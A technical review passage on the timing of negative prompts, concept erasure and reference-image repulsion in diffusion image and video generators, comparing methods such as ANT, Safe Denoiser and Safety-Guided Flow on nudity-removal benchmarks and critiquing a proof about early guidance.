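A better choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the results. With the threshold at zero, the method changed harmless pictures about as much as an ordinary negative prompt did (FID 52.05), yet only 2.1 percent of P4D attacks and 7.9 percent of MMA-Diff attacks succeeded.

However, the choice of negative words may have made the method look more effective than it is. The researchers picked terms that scored highly on images generated from P4D and MMA-Diff prompts, then tested on the same two sets. When they replaced these terms with eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok, the rate rose from 2.6 to 5.3 percent on P4D and from 16.4 to 27.1 percent on MMA-Diff. The new P4D rate was still far below the 33.1 percent for an ordinary negative prompt with the same words.

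The method also responds only to the concept it is given. The version for nudity let through around 90 percent of attacks aimed at violence. A combined version handled both, but took 6.4 seconds per image, compared with 4.8 for the single-concept version. An ordinary negative prompt took 3.2 seconds, because it needs two predictions per step and the single-concept version needs three. The settings also don't transfer automatically between models, since Stable Diffusion XL needed a threshold of 75 and Stable Diffusion 3 a much larger k.

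Concept Removal Guidance varies the strength of negative guidance from image to image as well as from step to step, so even a large advantage over a constant negative prompt doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from timing. A test could separate the two effects by recording the average strength at each step over many unsafe prompts, then applying those averages to every image as a fixed schedule. If the fixed schedule worked nearly as well, developers could get most of the benefit without measuring anything during generation.

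## 2025: two responses to the delay, erasing later or suppressing sooner

If a negative prompt can't act on its target in the first steps, a developer can let the content begin to form and remove it later, or try to make the negative prompt work sooner. In April 2025, one group used late removal to erase concepts such as nudity from an image generator. In September, another group applied negative prompts strongly from step 1 to keep video generators from producing videos that violate the laws of physics.

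### Following a prompt, then reversing it

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, introduced an erasure method called ANT. They had noticed that a sampler can follow a prompt for part of a run, then push away from the same prompt, and still produce a natural picture. With s for the guidance scale, the formula is

before the switch: guided prediction = empty + s × (prompt − empty)

after the switch: guided prediction = empty − s × (prompt − empty)

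The second line equals (1 + s) × empty − s × prompt, which is the formula for a negative prompt with an empty positive prompt. If the prompt is "a doctor", the sampler starts on a picture of a doctor, then empties the positive prompt and uses "a doctor" as the negative prompt.

Li and colleagues compared three switch points in 50-step runs. They number the steps from 50 down to 1, so a high number means an early switch.

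| Their number for the switch | First reversed step of 50 | Noise time t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 0.90 | The picture loses its structure |
| 35 | 16 | 0.70 | The attribute changes and the picture stays natural |
| 25 | 26 | 0.50 | Only fine details change |

With the switch at 35, a doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and old and young people became middle-aged. According to the researchers, the early steps lead the noise to a plausible picture of a person, and later steps can then steer away from one kind of person while keeping the picture natural.

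This agrees fairly well with the start-step test by Ban and colleagues, in which a negative prompt failed to remove an object if it started after step 11 of 30 (t = 0.63). That point lies between the switch that changed an attribute and the one that changed only details.

The loss of structure at 45 is harder to interpret because the evidence is a set of sample pictures and the sampler has no positive prompt after the switch. Switching at step 6 leaves 45 of the 50 steps without a description of what to draw, which could itself destroy the original layout. A comparison run that switched to an empty prompt at the same step, without the reversal, would have shown how much of the damage comes from the negative push.

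### Training the reversal into the model

Anyone who runs an openly released model can delete a safety rule from its sampler, so Li and colleagues built the reversal into the model's weights by fine-tuning, a further round of training. Earlier fine-tuning methods, such as ESD, teach the model to move away from the unwanted concept at every noise level. Li and colleagues argue that this disrupts the early steps that turn noise into a plausible layout and can leave artifacts in the picture.

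Their own training targets depend on the noise level. Let d be the prediction with the concept's name minus the prediction with an empty prompt, and let η set the strength:

early target for the concept = original empty prediction + η × d

late target for the concept = original empty prediction − η × d

target for the empty prompt = original empty prediction

Each training update uses one noise level from each side of the switch. The loss is a weighted sum of four squared distances from the targets, one each for the concept and the empty prompt at the early and late noise levels. The empty prompt needs protection because its prediction affects every guided image, so changing that prediction can damage unrelated concepts.

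The early part trains the model to keep following the unwanted prompt, which is odd in a safety method but gives the later steps a normal picture to alter.

The "late" steps begin surprisingly early, however. In training, the switch is at 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for artists' styles, which correspond to steps 8, 11 and 4 of 50 (t = 0.86, 0.80 and 0.94), even though a switch at 45 had ruined the pictures in the sampling test. Li and colleagues list these values without comparing alternatives. Perhaps fine-tuning works with an earlier switch because the rest of the user's prompt still describes the scene, whereas the sampling test reversed the whole prompt.

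For nudity, the method first acts at step 8 of 50, as does Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong preset. That is almost the same noise time as the start of the window that Ban and colleagues proposed (t = 0.87). The method therefore skips only the first seven steps, although its designers describe it as acting in the middle and late steps.

### What sparing the early steps costs

For their main result, on nudity, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran it on the 4,703 prompts from the Safe Latent Diffusion study. A detector counted 23 exposed body parts in the images, compared with 743 for the original model and 123 and 315 for the two versions of ESD. On ordinary prompts, FID rose only from 14.04 to 14.44.

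But choosing which weights to train accounts for more than a third of that improvement. The researchers measured how strongly the loss depended on each weight, repeated this for many prompts and starting noises, and trained only the weights that mattered every time. When they trained the whole denoising network instead, the detector found 295 exposed parts. That is between the results of the two ESD versions, neither of which exempts the early noise levels. When they chose the weights from a single prompt and starting noise, the detector found 323. The figure of 23 is therefore poor evidence that the timing helps.

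A test on celebrities isolates the effect of timing better. The aim was to erase 100 celebrities while keeping 100 others, and a face recogniser checked the portraits.

| What the training does | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Erases at all noise levels, protects the empty prompt | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Erases late only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Erases late, preserves the concept early | 9.1% | 85.5% |
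| Full method: also protects the empty prompt | 4.3% | 88.1% |

The top and bottom rows both protect the empty prompt but differ in what they do to the concept at early noise levels. When the early levels are spared, the recogniser identifies nearly 10 percentage points more of the celebrities who should stay, but it also identifies erased celebrities ten times as often. Ban and colleagues' window had a similar trade-off, preserving more of the picture but missing more objects. If the erased concept is unsafe, a tenfold rise in failures could easily outweigh the benefit.

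The middle rows show that leaving the early levels out of the erasure loss isn't enough to protect them. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the model uses the same weights at every noise level, so training on late levels also changes its behavior at early ones. Adding the explicit early target preserved more of the celebrities meant to be kept but also brought back more of the erased ones.

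When erasing 100 artists' styles, ANT had only a small lead over MACE, an earlier method for erasing many concepts. The overall score, which is the CLIP score for kept styles minus the score for erased ones, was 6.18 for ANT and 5.99 for MACE. ANT erased more, but MACE kept the other styles better, with a CLIP score of 28.58 against ANT's 26.78.

Li and colleagues leave it to future work to study prompts written to defeat the erasure. Such prompts would be a hard test for a model that still follows an unsafe request in its first denoising steps.

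### Lagged suppression in video generators

Hao and colleagues addressed a different problem, that video generators often produce realistic footage of impossible events, such as a tennis ball that hits the ground without deforming or bouncing properly. They had a language model work out what should happen in the scene, then write a counterfactual prompt that keeps the scene but violates the relevant physical law. For water vapour meeting cool glass, for example, the counterfactual prompt describes droplets covering the glass from the beginning instead of forming gradually.

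Using the counterfactual as a negative prompt brought only limited improvement. Hao and colleagues blame what they call lagged suppression, and express a negative prompt's effect on the layout as

effect on layout ∝ −w × ‖v‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos θ

Here Δ is the positive prediction minus the negative one, w is the guidance scale, and θ is the angle between Δ and a vector v. The vector v is the direction in which a change to the noisy input alters the noise prediction most (the leading eigenvector of the denoiser's Jacobian matrix). Early in a run, this direction corresponds to broad layout. Hao and colleagues treat ‖v‖ and θ as fixed, so the effect depends on the size of Δ, which in their account stays small until the layout exists.

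They also describe a cumulative trajectory bias. Even in later steps, the network computes the negative prediction from an image that the positive prompt has been shaping since step 1. The negative prediction therefore reflects what is already in the image, which limits how much it can remove. Ban and colleagues would see the same dependence as useful, because a negative prompt can cancel an object only after the noisy image shows where the object is.

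### Constant length and separate trajectories

Against the lag, Hao and colleagues scale the difference to a constant length:

guided prediction = positive + λ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

They found that λ = 30 generally worked best. Suppose Δ has length 2 early in the run and 20 late. With w = 6.5, an ordinary negative prompt pushes by 13 and then by 130. The constant-length version pushes by 30 both times, so it is stronger at the start and weaker at the end.

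To counter the trajectory bias, the method generates two videos in parallel, one from the user's prompt and one from the counterfactual prompt. Each has its own noisy latent, and at every step the sampler pushes the first video's prediction away from the second's. This takes four network predictions per step instead of two.

Separate trajectories may also weaken cancellation. If the ball is on the left in one video and on the right in the other, their difference includes the ball's position as well as its faulty bounce. Keeping the same scene in the counterfactual presumably limits this problem, but the two videos can still have different layouts.

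Hao and colleagues tested each remedy on Wan2.1-14B, an open video generator, using 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. An automatic judge scored the videos for physical plausibility, with higher scores meaning more plausible.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B alone | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual prompts, neither remedy | 0.43 |
| Separate trajectories only | 0.47 |
| Constant length only | 0.48 |
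| Both remedies | 0.50 |
| Both remedies, with Wan2.1's default negative prompt | 0.47 |

Either remedy alone provides more than half of the improvement from 0.43 to 0.50. The better versions differ only slightly, since 0.02 on 160 prompts equals about three videos going from the worst possible score to the best. For CogVideoX-5B, another open generator, the researchers report results only for the complete method, which raised the score from 0.47 to 0.49. On a second benchmark, the physics score for Wan2.1 stayed at 0.35. Hao and colleagues note that the judge there isn't given the prompt and may miss finer physical errors.

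The ablation shows that the remedies help, but it doesn't show that acting sooner is the reason. Keeping the length constant changes both the total strength of the push and its timing. Applying constant length in only the first steps and in only the later steps, in separate runs, would separate the two effects.

### Is the difference small at first?

The explanation depends on the size of Δ at each step, and published measurements of that size conflict. The measurements below all compare a prompt with an empty prompt rather than a positive prompt with a negative one, so they test the explanation only indirectly.

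Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) support it in *C²FG*. They prove that the difference between the two predictions can't exceed a constant times a/b², where a and b are the weights on the image and the noise. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, this limit rises about 18-fold from t = 0.8 to t = 0.2. They also measured the difference and found that it grows during denoising, while the predictions point in increasingly different directions.

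However, Gao and colleagues measure scores, which are noise predictions divided by the noise weight, with the sign reversed. The noise weight shrinks during denoising, so dividing by it enlarges late differences. The same limit rises about 9-fold for the noise predictions themselves. It is also only an upper bound, so the actual difference can follow a different pattern.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Diffusion via Hybrid Data-Pipeline Parallelism Based on Conditional Guidance Scheduling*, found such a pattern while studying when two processors could safely share the work of the two predictions. They measured the difference between the predictions relative to the size of the empty-prompt prediction. Averaged over 5,000 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, this relative difference starts high, reaches its lowest point around step 15 of 50 (t = 0.72), and rises again towards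 the end.

In flow-matching models, the early difference can be even larger. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *MAMBO-G* that the relative difference peaks at the first step and drops within a few steps. They explain that it isn't zero at pure noise because the best prediction for a prompt is then the average of all images that fit it. The difference between the two velocity predictions is therefore the difference between two average images, whatever the starting noise.

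Studies also disagree about whether the two predictions become more or less alike during denoising. Gao and colleagues measured them becoming less alike, but *How Much To Guide* (2025) cites earlier work in which they became more alike. In its own tests, they were highly similar almost throughout denoising in several models.

### Small in one unit, large in another

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measures. On the straight-line schedule of flow matching, the difference in noise predictions is 1 − t times the difference in velocities. At t = 0.9 it is a tenth as large, and at t = 1, where denoising starts, it is zero. Wan2.1 predicts velocities, so the noise difference could be tiny at the start, as Hao and colleagues say, even while the velocity difference, which the sampler uses to update the video, is near its peak.

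In older models too, a small early difference in noise predictions need not have a small effect. In the basic sampler by Song and colleagues, dividing the noisy image by its image weight puts it on the scale of the finished picture. Each step then subtracts the noise prediction times the fall in b/a. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, b/a falls by about 9 over the first fifth of the noise levels and by less than 0.6 over the last fifth. A constant difference in noise predictions therefore moves the picture roughly 16 times as far in the first fifth as in the last, not counting how later steps respond.

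Once units are taken into account, it is hard to accept that early negative prompts fail simply because Δ is small. But units don't fully settle the question, because Jung and colleagues compared noise predictions directly and still found a large early difference.

The fixed angle is doubtful for another reason. Zhu and colleagues compared the direction of the difference across starting noises for the same prompt. The cosine similarity was about 1 at t = 1 and dropped quickly below t = 0.8. If all runs start with the same direction and then diverge, the direction must turn in nearly all of them, so the angle θ could stay fixed only if the layout direction turned in step.

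These measurements better fit Ban and colleagues' account, in which the early push is badly aimed, whatever its size. If the prompt "glasses" yields something like the average picture of glasses at pure noise, that would also explain why Ban and colleagues saw early negative predictions tend towards the middle of the image.

Other evidence suggests that early guidance can be powerful. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) describes a method that, like *Normalized Attention Guidance*, works inside the attention layers. It produced nearly the full gain when applied in the early steps and none when applied in the later ones. Neither method subtracts finished predictions, so their results don't show that an ordinary negative prompt would do as well.

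### Forcing early suppression without ruining the layout

Hao and colleagues have good reason to want early suppression, even if their account of the delay is incomplete. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) includes an example from Wan2.1 in which an object's path appears within the first five denoising steps. A correction applied only after the picture forms would come too late to prevent a wrong path.

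However, Ban and colleagues warn that early negative prompts distort the layout, and Zhu and colleagues recommend weakening ordinary guidance when the relative difference is large, which mostly means in the first steps. This halved the time Wan2.1-14B needed for comparable quality, though another group improved the same model by adding a push at the start. With the weaker early guidance, an automatic quality score for the image generator Qwen-Image rose from 0.20 to 1.02 at the highest resolution tested.

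The two results are compatible if the content of the push matters more than its timing. Zhu and colleagues reduce a push away from the average of everything, and that push is crude and identical for every starting noise. The counterfactual prompt describes the same ball and ground as the user's prompt, so the average videos for the two prompts should be similar. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining difference should concern the bounce. When the prompt is "a woman" and the negative prompt is "glasses", almost nothing cancels at the start, and the push contains a whole misplaced object.

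Keeping the push at a constant length also limits the damage, since it can't grow with the difference. The push continues to the last step, so it avoids the early stop that precedes reverse activation. But when two prompts are nearly identical, Δ may consist largely of the network's errors, and scaling it up would amplify them.

The default negative prompt complicates this account because it isn't matched to the scene, yet with both remedies it scored 0.47, well above the unmodified model's 0.40. Either early suppression with a generic prompt does little harm, or the plausibility score doesn't detect the harm. We can't tell which from the score, because it doesn't compare each video with the one the model would have made otherwise. Ban and colleagues made that comparison for images. Hao and colleagues want the motion to change, so they may not consider a different layout a harm.

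A safety system could use the matched prompt without the rest of the method. Its negative prompt would describe the user's own scene with the unsafe element added, rather than just the word "nudity", so subtracting it early would leave the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. Hao and colleagues tested only physical errors, so the effect on unsafe images is unknown.

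## 2025 and 2026: evidence that the earliest steps decide whether unsafe content appears

Much of the evidence on when unsafe content becomes fixed comes from reference-image repulsion, which steers the predicted clean image away from a stored set of unsafe images, instead of away from words, during denoising. In tests published in 2026, repulsion prevented the most nudity when it ran for the first fifth or two fifths of denoising and then stopped. Ban and colleagues, however, had found that the first five of 30 steps of negative prompting contributed nothing to removing an object. The two results concern different kinds of guidance and steps that only partly overlap, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

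### Safe Denoiser: subtracting an average of unsafe images

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Safe Denoiser in February 2025. It builds on the fact that an ideal predicted clean image is an average of all the training images that could be hidden under the current noise. Some of those images are safe and some are unsafe. If p is the probability that the hidden image is unsafe, then

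predicted clean image = (1 − p) × safe average + p × unsafe average

Solving for the safe average gives the paper's main result:

safe average = predicted clean image + p/(1 − p) × (predicted clean image − unsafe average)

If the prediction for one number in the latent grid is 0.6, the unsafe average is 1.0 and p is 0.2, then the weight p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the safe average is 0.6 − 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.5. The weight grows as the image looks more likely to be unsafe. Dynamic Negative Guidance uses the same odds, but here the direction of the push comes from pictures.

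The formula needs an unsafe average and a value for p. To compute the average, Kim and colleagues stored 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from the prompts in the Safe Latent Diffusion study and that an automatic nudity detector had scored above 0.6. At each step, they average these images, giving more weight to those closest to the current image.

Computing p exactly would mean comparing the current image with billions of safe training images as well. The researchers therefore leave out the comparison with safe images and set the weight to a constant times the average closeness to the stored images. If that closeness is below a threshold, the method leaves the image alone. Because the simplified weight ignores resemblance to safe images, it can be too high for a harmless beach photograph that resembles some of the stored nudes but many more safe photographs.

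### Why Safe Denoiser stops at t = 0.78

In the nudity tests, the push acts only from t = 1.0 to 0.78, or roughly the first 11 of 50 steps. The formula holds at every noise level, so it doesn't require this limit. For an unsafe image, the exact odds would usually start low and then rise, as in Dynamic Negative Guidance.

The researchers stop because, near the end of denoising, an average of stored pictures is a poor guide to fine detail, and subtracting it damaged the images. They also reason that early steps establish the overall content, which is what they want to change. They call the exact window a heuristic and don't compare it with others.

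The same paper applies the push at different steps in other experiments. To make a face generator produce fewer women, it uses all steps. To stop a model of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from drawing Chihuahuas, it uses t = 0.8 to 0.2, skipping the first fifth. A classifier then recognised none of the requested Chihuahuas, compared with 68 percent before. But it also recognised only 14 percent of the images from the other 999 classes, down from 76 percent. Because the other classes were damaged so much, the missing Chihuahuas aren't good evidence that a later window works.

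The early push reduces unsafe images even without a text-based safety method. On MMA-Diffusion, a set of 1,000 prompts written to elicit sexual images, the attack success rate was 96.2 percent without protection and 63.3 percent with Safe Denoiser alone, so guidance that was active for about a fifth of the run prevented a third of the unsafe images. SAFREE, a text-based method that finds unsafe words in a prompt and shifts their vectors away from unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 60.1 percent, and the two methods together lowered it to 46.9 percent.

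Stored reference images can also help remove content that a prompt never mentions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* when prompted for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings. A text filter has nothing to remove because the prompt doesn't mention Munch or the painting. Safe Denoiser used four versions of the painting as references and removed Munch's style while keeping Barbie.

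### Shielded Diffusion also acts early

*Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) had already found that repulsion was concentrated in the early steps, even though the method did not restrict it to a set range of steps. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each reference image and moves the predicted clean image only if it falls inside a ball, pushing it straight out to the surface. With a radius of 200, a prediction at a distance of 150 from the reference image moves by 50.

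The repulsion was active in 40 percent of runs at t = 0.8 and in 21 percent at t = 0.6. Once it stopped in a run, it often stayed off until the end. The repulsion was small, usually less than 5 percent of the size of the model's own denoising direction.

But this test was about variety, not safety. The references were earlier pictures for the same prompt and the current predictions for other pictures in the same batch. Early predictions for one prompt are all close to the same blurry average, so they are bound to fall inside each other's balls, whatever they show. The early activity may therefore reflect this similarity. The more useful finding for safety is that runs tend to stay away from the references after the push ends.

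### Safety-Guided Flow: one formula for both methods

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tried to explain why early repulsion works. (Two of them had also worked on Safe Denoiser.) Their method begins by measuring how close the predicted clean image x is to a stored image y:

closeness = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Closeness is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The method then uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of data, the maximum mean discrepancy, and moves the prediction in the direction that increases it fastest:

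push = λ × (2/σ²) × Z × (x − weighted average of the stored images)

Here λ is the strength, Z is the average closeness to all stored images, and each image's weight in the average is proportional to its closeness. The sampler adds the push to the predicted clean image and then takes its usual step.

The new push has the same direction as in Safe Denoiser if both use the same σ. It matches Shielded Diffusion less closely. With a single stored image, the new push is strongest at a distance of σ and weaker nearer or farther away, whereas Shielded Diffusion pushes hardest at the centre of the ball. Choosing σ can make the two forces equal at only one distance.

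Kim and colleagues' implementation recomputes σ each time it applies the push, using the distances to some of the nearest stored images, so that the closeness to those images is always around 0.05. If a picture is twice as far from every reference, the push is half as large, whereas with a fixed σ it could become negligible. A picture that is already safe therefore still receives a noticeable push while the guidance window is open, and the method relies on closing the window to stop the push.

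### The critical-window theorem

Kim and colleagues support the early window with a theorem from control theory, which engineers use to keep robots away from obstacles. They measure time as s, which runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, so s = 1 − t. A function h gives an image's safety margin, which is positive if the image is safe, negative if it is unsafe, and zero on the border between the two.

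The theorem makes two assumptions about images near the border, where h is between −δ and δ:

- a push of strength β raises h at a rate of at least μ × β
- the model's own denoising changes h, up or down, at a rate of at most L × |h|

If L is constant, the theorem states that the margin reaches δ by a deadline c whenever

e^(Lc) × h(0) + μ × ∫₀ᶜ e^(L(c − u)) β(u) du ≥ δ

The factor e^(L(c − u)) is the weight of a push at time u. With L = 2 and a deadline of c = 0.4 (t = 0.6), a push at the start has weight e^0.8 = 2.23, one at s = 0.2 has weight e^0.4 = 1.49, and one at the deadline has weight 1. If the total amount of guidance is fixed, it would be best to use it as early as possible. Kim, Kim and Park summarise this on their conference poster for *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)* as "Earlier guidance is provably better."

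The weights reflect compounding. The second assumption allows denoising to move an unsafe image further from the border at a rate proportional to how far past the border it already is. An early push reduces that distance before it can compound.

### A gap in the proof

The argument depends on the image being on the unsafe side. The second assumption limits how fast denoising can change h, so in the worst case h falls at the rate L × |h|. If h is negative, −L|h| equals Lh, and the proof's central inequality follows:

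rate of change of h ≥ Lh + μβ

If h is positive, −L|h| equals −Lh, and the assumptions guarantee only

rate of change of h ≥ −Lh + μβ

The proof uses the first inequality in both cases. On the safe side, the exponent changes sign, which also changes whether early action is preferred.

| Time s | Noise time t | Weight of a push, unsafe side | Weight of a push, safe side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.23 | 0.45 |
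| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Denoising may shrink the margin of a sample that is already on the safe side, and a margin gained early has more time to shrink. If so, guidance just before the deadline gives a better guarantee than earlier guidance.

This matters because the stated theorem can fail. Suppose an image starts slightly safe, with h = 0.1, the target margin δ is 0.2, and there is no guidance. The theorem guarantees a margin of at least 0.2 by the deadline, because 2.23 × 0.1 = 0.223. But the assumptions allow denoising to shrink the margin to 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

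A weaker version of the theorem holds. If a run starts on the unsafe side and only needs to reach the border, the published weights are correct, and early pushes do count more. The assumptions also prevent the run from slipping back across the border, because the worst-case drift is zero there. But the theorem is stated for a positive margin, and any run that gains one must spend some time on the safe side.

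The assumptions may also fit the early steps poorly. Kim and colleagues argue that denoising has little effect near the border because an image gets that close to unsafe content only towards the end of a run, when the model makes small changes. But the theorem applies this assumption from step 1. If images approach the border only late, the theorem barely applies to the early steps it is meant to explain.

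Turning the guidance off at the deadline requires also assuming that denoising alone never makes a safe image unsafe after that point. Even if that is true, it makes stopping harmless, not beneficial. Under the first assumption, every additional push raises the safety margin, so a longer window at the same strength should never produce more unsafe images, but in the experiments it did.

### Three tests of the guidance window

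The evidence for the early window therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and added their method to SAFREE. They tested 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and the 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, all intended to elicit nudity. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector's nudity score exceeded 0.6. Their reference images were the same 515 that Safe Denoiser used.

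Three tests varied the window. The first always opened it at t = 1.0 and closed it later and later, with the same strength λ at every step. The second lengthened the window but lowered λ to keep the total amount of guidance the same. The third moved the window later while keeping the strength and the window's approximate length the same.

| Lengthened window, noise time t | λ with equal strength | λ with equal total | Moved window (λ = 0.03) | Approximate steps in moved window |
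|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 1–10 |
| 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.8 to 0.6 | 11–20 |
| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.6 to 0.4 | 21–30 |
| 1.0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.4 to 0.2 | 31–40 |
| 1.0 to 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0063 | 0.2 to 0.05 | 41–48 |

In all three tests and for all three sets of prompts, the attack success rate was lowest when the guidance acted from t = 1.0 to 0.8 or from 1.0 to 0.6. It rose as the window became longer or moved later.

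Moving the window is the cleanest test of timing because little else changes. Differences in units don't explain the result either. The experiment used Stable Diffusion's schedule and the sampler from Ho and colleagues. With these, a constant push on the predicted clean image shifts the picture by about 88 percent of the push's length over the first window and by 74 to 85 percent over the others, not counting how later steps respond. The direct effect is therefore similar in every window, and the results differ because of how the rest of the run builds on it.

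In the equal-total test, a longer window weakens guidance in the early steps. The first ten steps get a λ of 0.03 with the shortest window and about a fifth of that with the longest. Longer windows should therefore produce more unsafe images if the early steps matter most. They do, which agrees with the result of moving the window.

### Why would a longer window be less safe?

The equal-strength test is more surprising because every version applies guidance with the same λ in the first ten steps, so the additional unsafe images must come from guidance after that. Kim and colleagues show sample images in which nudity disappears with the short window and returns as the window gets longer. They suggest that prolonged guidance destabilises denoising and leaves images stuck in unsafe regions.

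A toy model illustrates the idea by generating points in eight clusters arranged in a ring, with one cluster marked as unsafe. Guidance at every step left some points near the unsafe cluster or distorted the neighbouring ones. Stopping the guidance halfway brought the result slightly closer to the seven safe clusters (a squared distance of 0.937 instead of 1.009).

The strength of the guidance may be part of the explanation. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a λ of 0.0015 from t = 1.0 to 0.6. The equal-strength test used a λ of 0.03, which is 20 times larger, and because σ adapts to the distance, the push doesn't fade much once a picture is safe. Such a strong, persistent push could easily make a safe picture unsafe, including by moving it towards kinds of nudity that the 515 references don't cover. Kim and colleagues didn't test longer windows at the weaker setting, where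 they might do no harm.

Repeating the tests with Safe Denoiser in place of the new method gave the same pattern, except that the longest window at equal strength didn't follow the trend on Ring-A-Bell. That set has only 79 prompts, so one image changes its rate by 1.3 percentage points, and small differences between windows may be chance.

None of the windows starts between t = 1.0 and 0.8, so the experiments show that the first ten steps matter as a group, but not whether steps 1 to 5 contribute anything or steps 6 to 10 produce the whole effect.

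### How much nudity the method prevents

The main results compare the methods on the same prompts. FID and CLIP scores come from ordinary captions of everyday photographs.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
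| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |

Adding Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE cut the number of unsafe images for Ring-A-Bell from 22 to 4 out of 79. The gain was smaller for MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts are often incoherent as text but effective against this model. On those prompts, combining repulsion with Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than combining it with SAFREE, even though SAFREE is stronger on its own. With both combinations, harmless images matched their prompts slightly less well.

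Safe Denoiser added about 0.1 seconds to SAFREE's 4.22 seconds per image. Most of the effort lies in collecting the references, since Safe Denoiser became less effective with fewer of them.

These figures don't show that the early window caused the improvement over Safe Denoiser. Safety-Guided Flow acted for longer, until t = 0.6 instead of 0.78, and used a different formula for the strength. The table has no full-length version of either method.

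*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), published in October, later improved on these results by adding a controller to an existing safety method. At every step, the controller selects strong suppression, cautious suppression or the original method alone. With SAFREE, the attack success rates were 2.5, 13.7 and 16.7 percent on the same three sets. The controller's selection depends on the current state of the image, so low rates evidently don't require a fixed early window.

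### Early stopping and image quality

The case for stopping early is stronger for image quality than for safety. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small set of photographs until it copied them, then used those photographs as references. They measured how similar each generated image was to the training images and reported the 95th percentile to capture the closest copies. A lower score means less copying.

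| Guidance window | Similarity to training images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.338 | 32.44 | 30.93 |
| 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.328 | 35.66 | 30.93 |
| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.334 | 36.97 | 31.15 |
| 1.0 to 0.2 | 0.324 | 40.35 | 31.32 |
| 1.0 to 0.05 | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |

The paper's main table gives 0.328 for the shortest window, which is probably the figure for the next one down. If the correct figure is 0.338, ten steps of guidance reduced copying more than four fifths as much as full-length guidance did. Full-length guidance gave a worse FID (43.07) than no guidance. Stopping early gave a better one (32.44), presumably because the unguided model copies a few photographs and so produces too little variety.

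Copying, unlike nudity, was lowest with the longest window. The differences are small and not perfectly regular, but they contradict a general rule that longer guidance is less safe. Copying may depend more on detail, which forms late. The theory of decision periods also places copying after the choice of class.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, found a clearer version of this in text models. They adapted Safe Denoiser to models that start from fully masked text and fill in the words over many steps. To reduce toxic text, they applied the guidance in the first quarter of the run, following the image research. To reduce copying of training text, continuing the guidance until three quarters of the way through the run worked better than stopping halfway, and the starting step hardly mattered. Kim and colleagues exclude some text models from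 their theory because certain fast samplers make their largest changes late.

In a test of variety with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model, late guidance added little variety and worsened FID. The references were ordinary photographs of the class in the prompt. Full-length guidance raised the variety score from 2.88 to 3.13 and worsened FID from 29.77 to 36.81. Stopping guidance at t = 0.78 gave a variety score of 3.08 and an FID of 31.81, or about 80 percent of the gain in variety with 29 percent of the increase in FID. Similarly, the pictures of Barbie were sharp and free of Munch's style with the shortest guidance window, but longer windows progressively distorted her and the background.

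### Can a text negative prompt use the same window?

Repulsion compares the whole predicted image with whole stored images and gives the most weight to the nearest ones, so, unlike an ordinary negative prompt, it doesn't have to locate its target first. Even a blurry preview has some broad arrangement of colours and shapes, so repulsion can be matched to the image before it is clear where a body will be. The counterfactual prompts of Hao and colleagues are also matched to the image, because they describe the user's own scene. Early repulsion is therefore probably better targeted than an early "nudity" prompt, though no one has compared the two directly.

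The findings on timing conflict less than the words "early" and "late" suggest. The window that Ban and colleagues proposed opens at t = 0.87, and the best windows for repulsion close at t = 0.8 or 0.6. Both findings therefore support guidance between about t = 0.87 and 0.8, and probably for some time after that. They differ only on the first few steps, which the repulsion tests never isolated.

The kind of content may matter too. A naked figure can fill much more of a picture than a pair of glasses. According to the theory of decision periods, larger differences are settled sooner. If that applies here, nudity could be decided at earlier steps than glasses, even with the same type of guidance.

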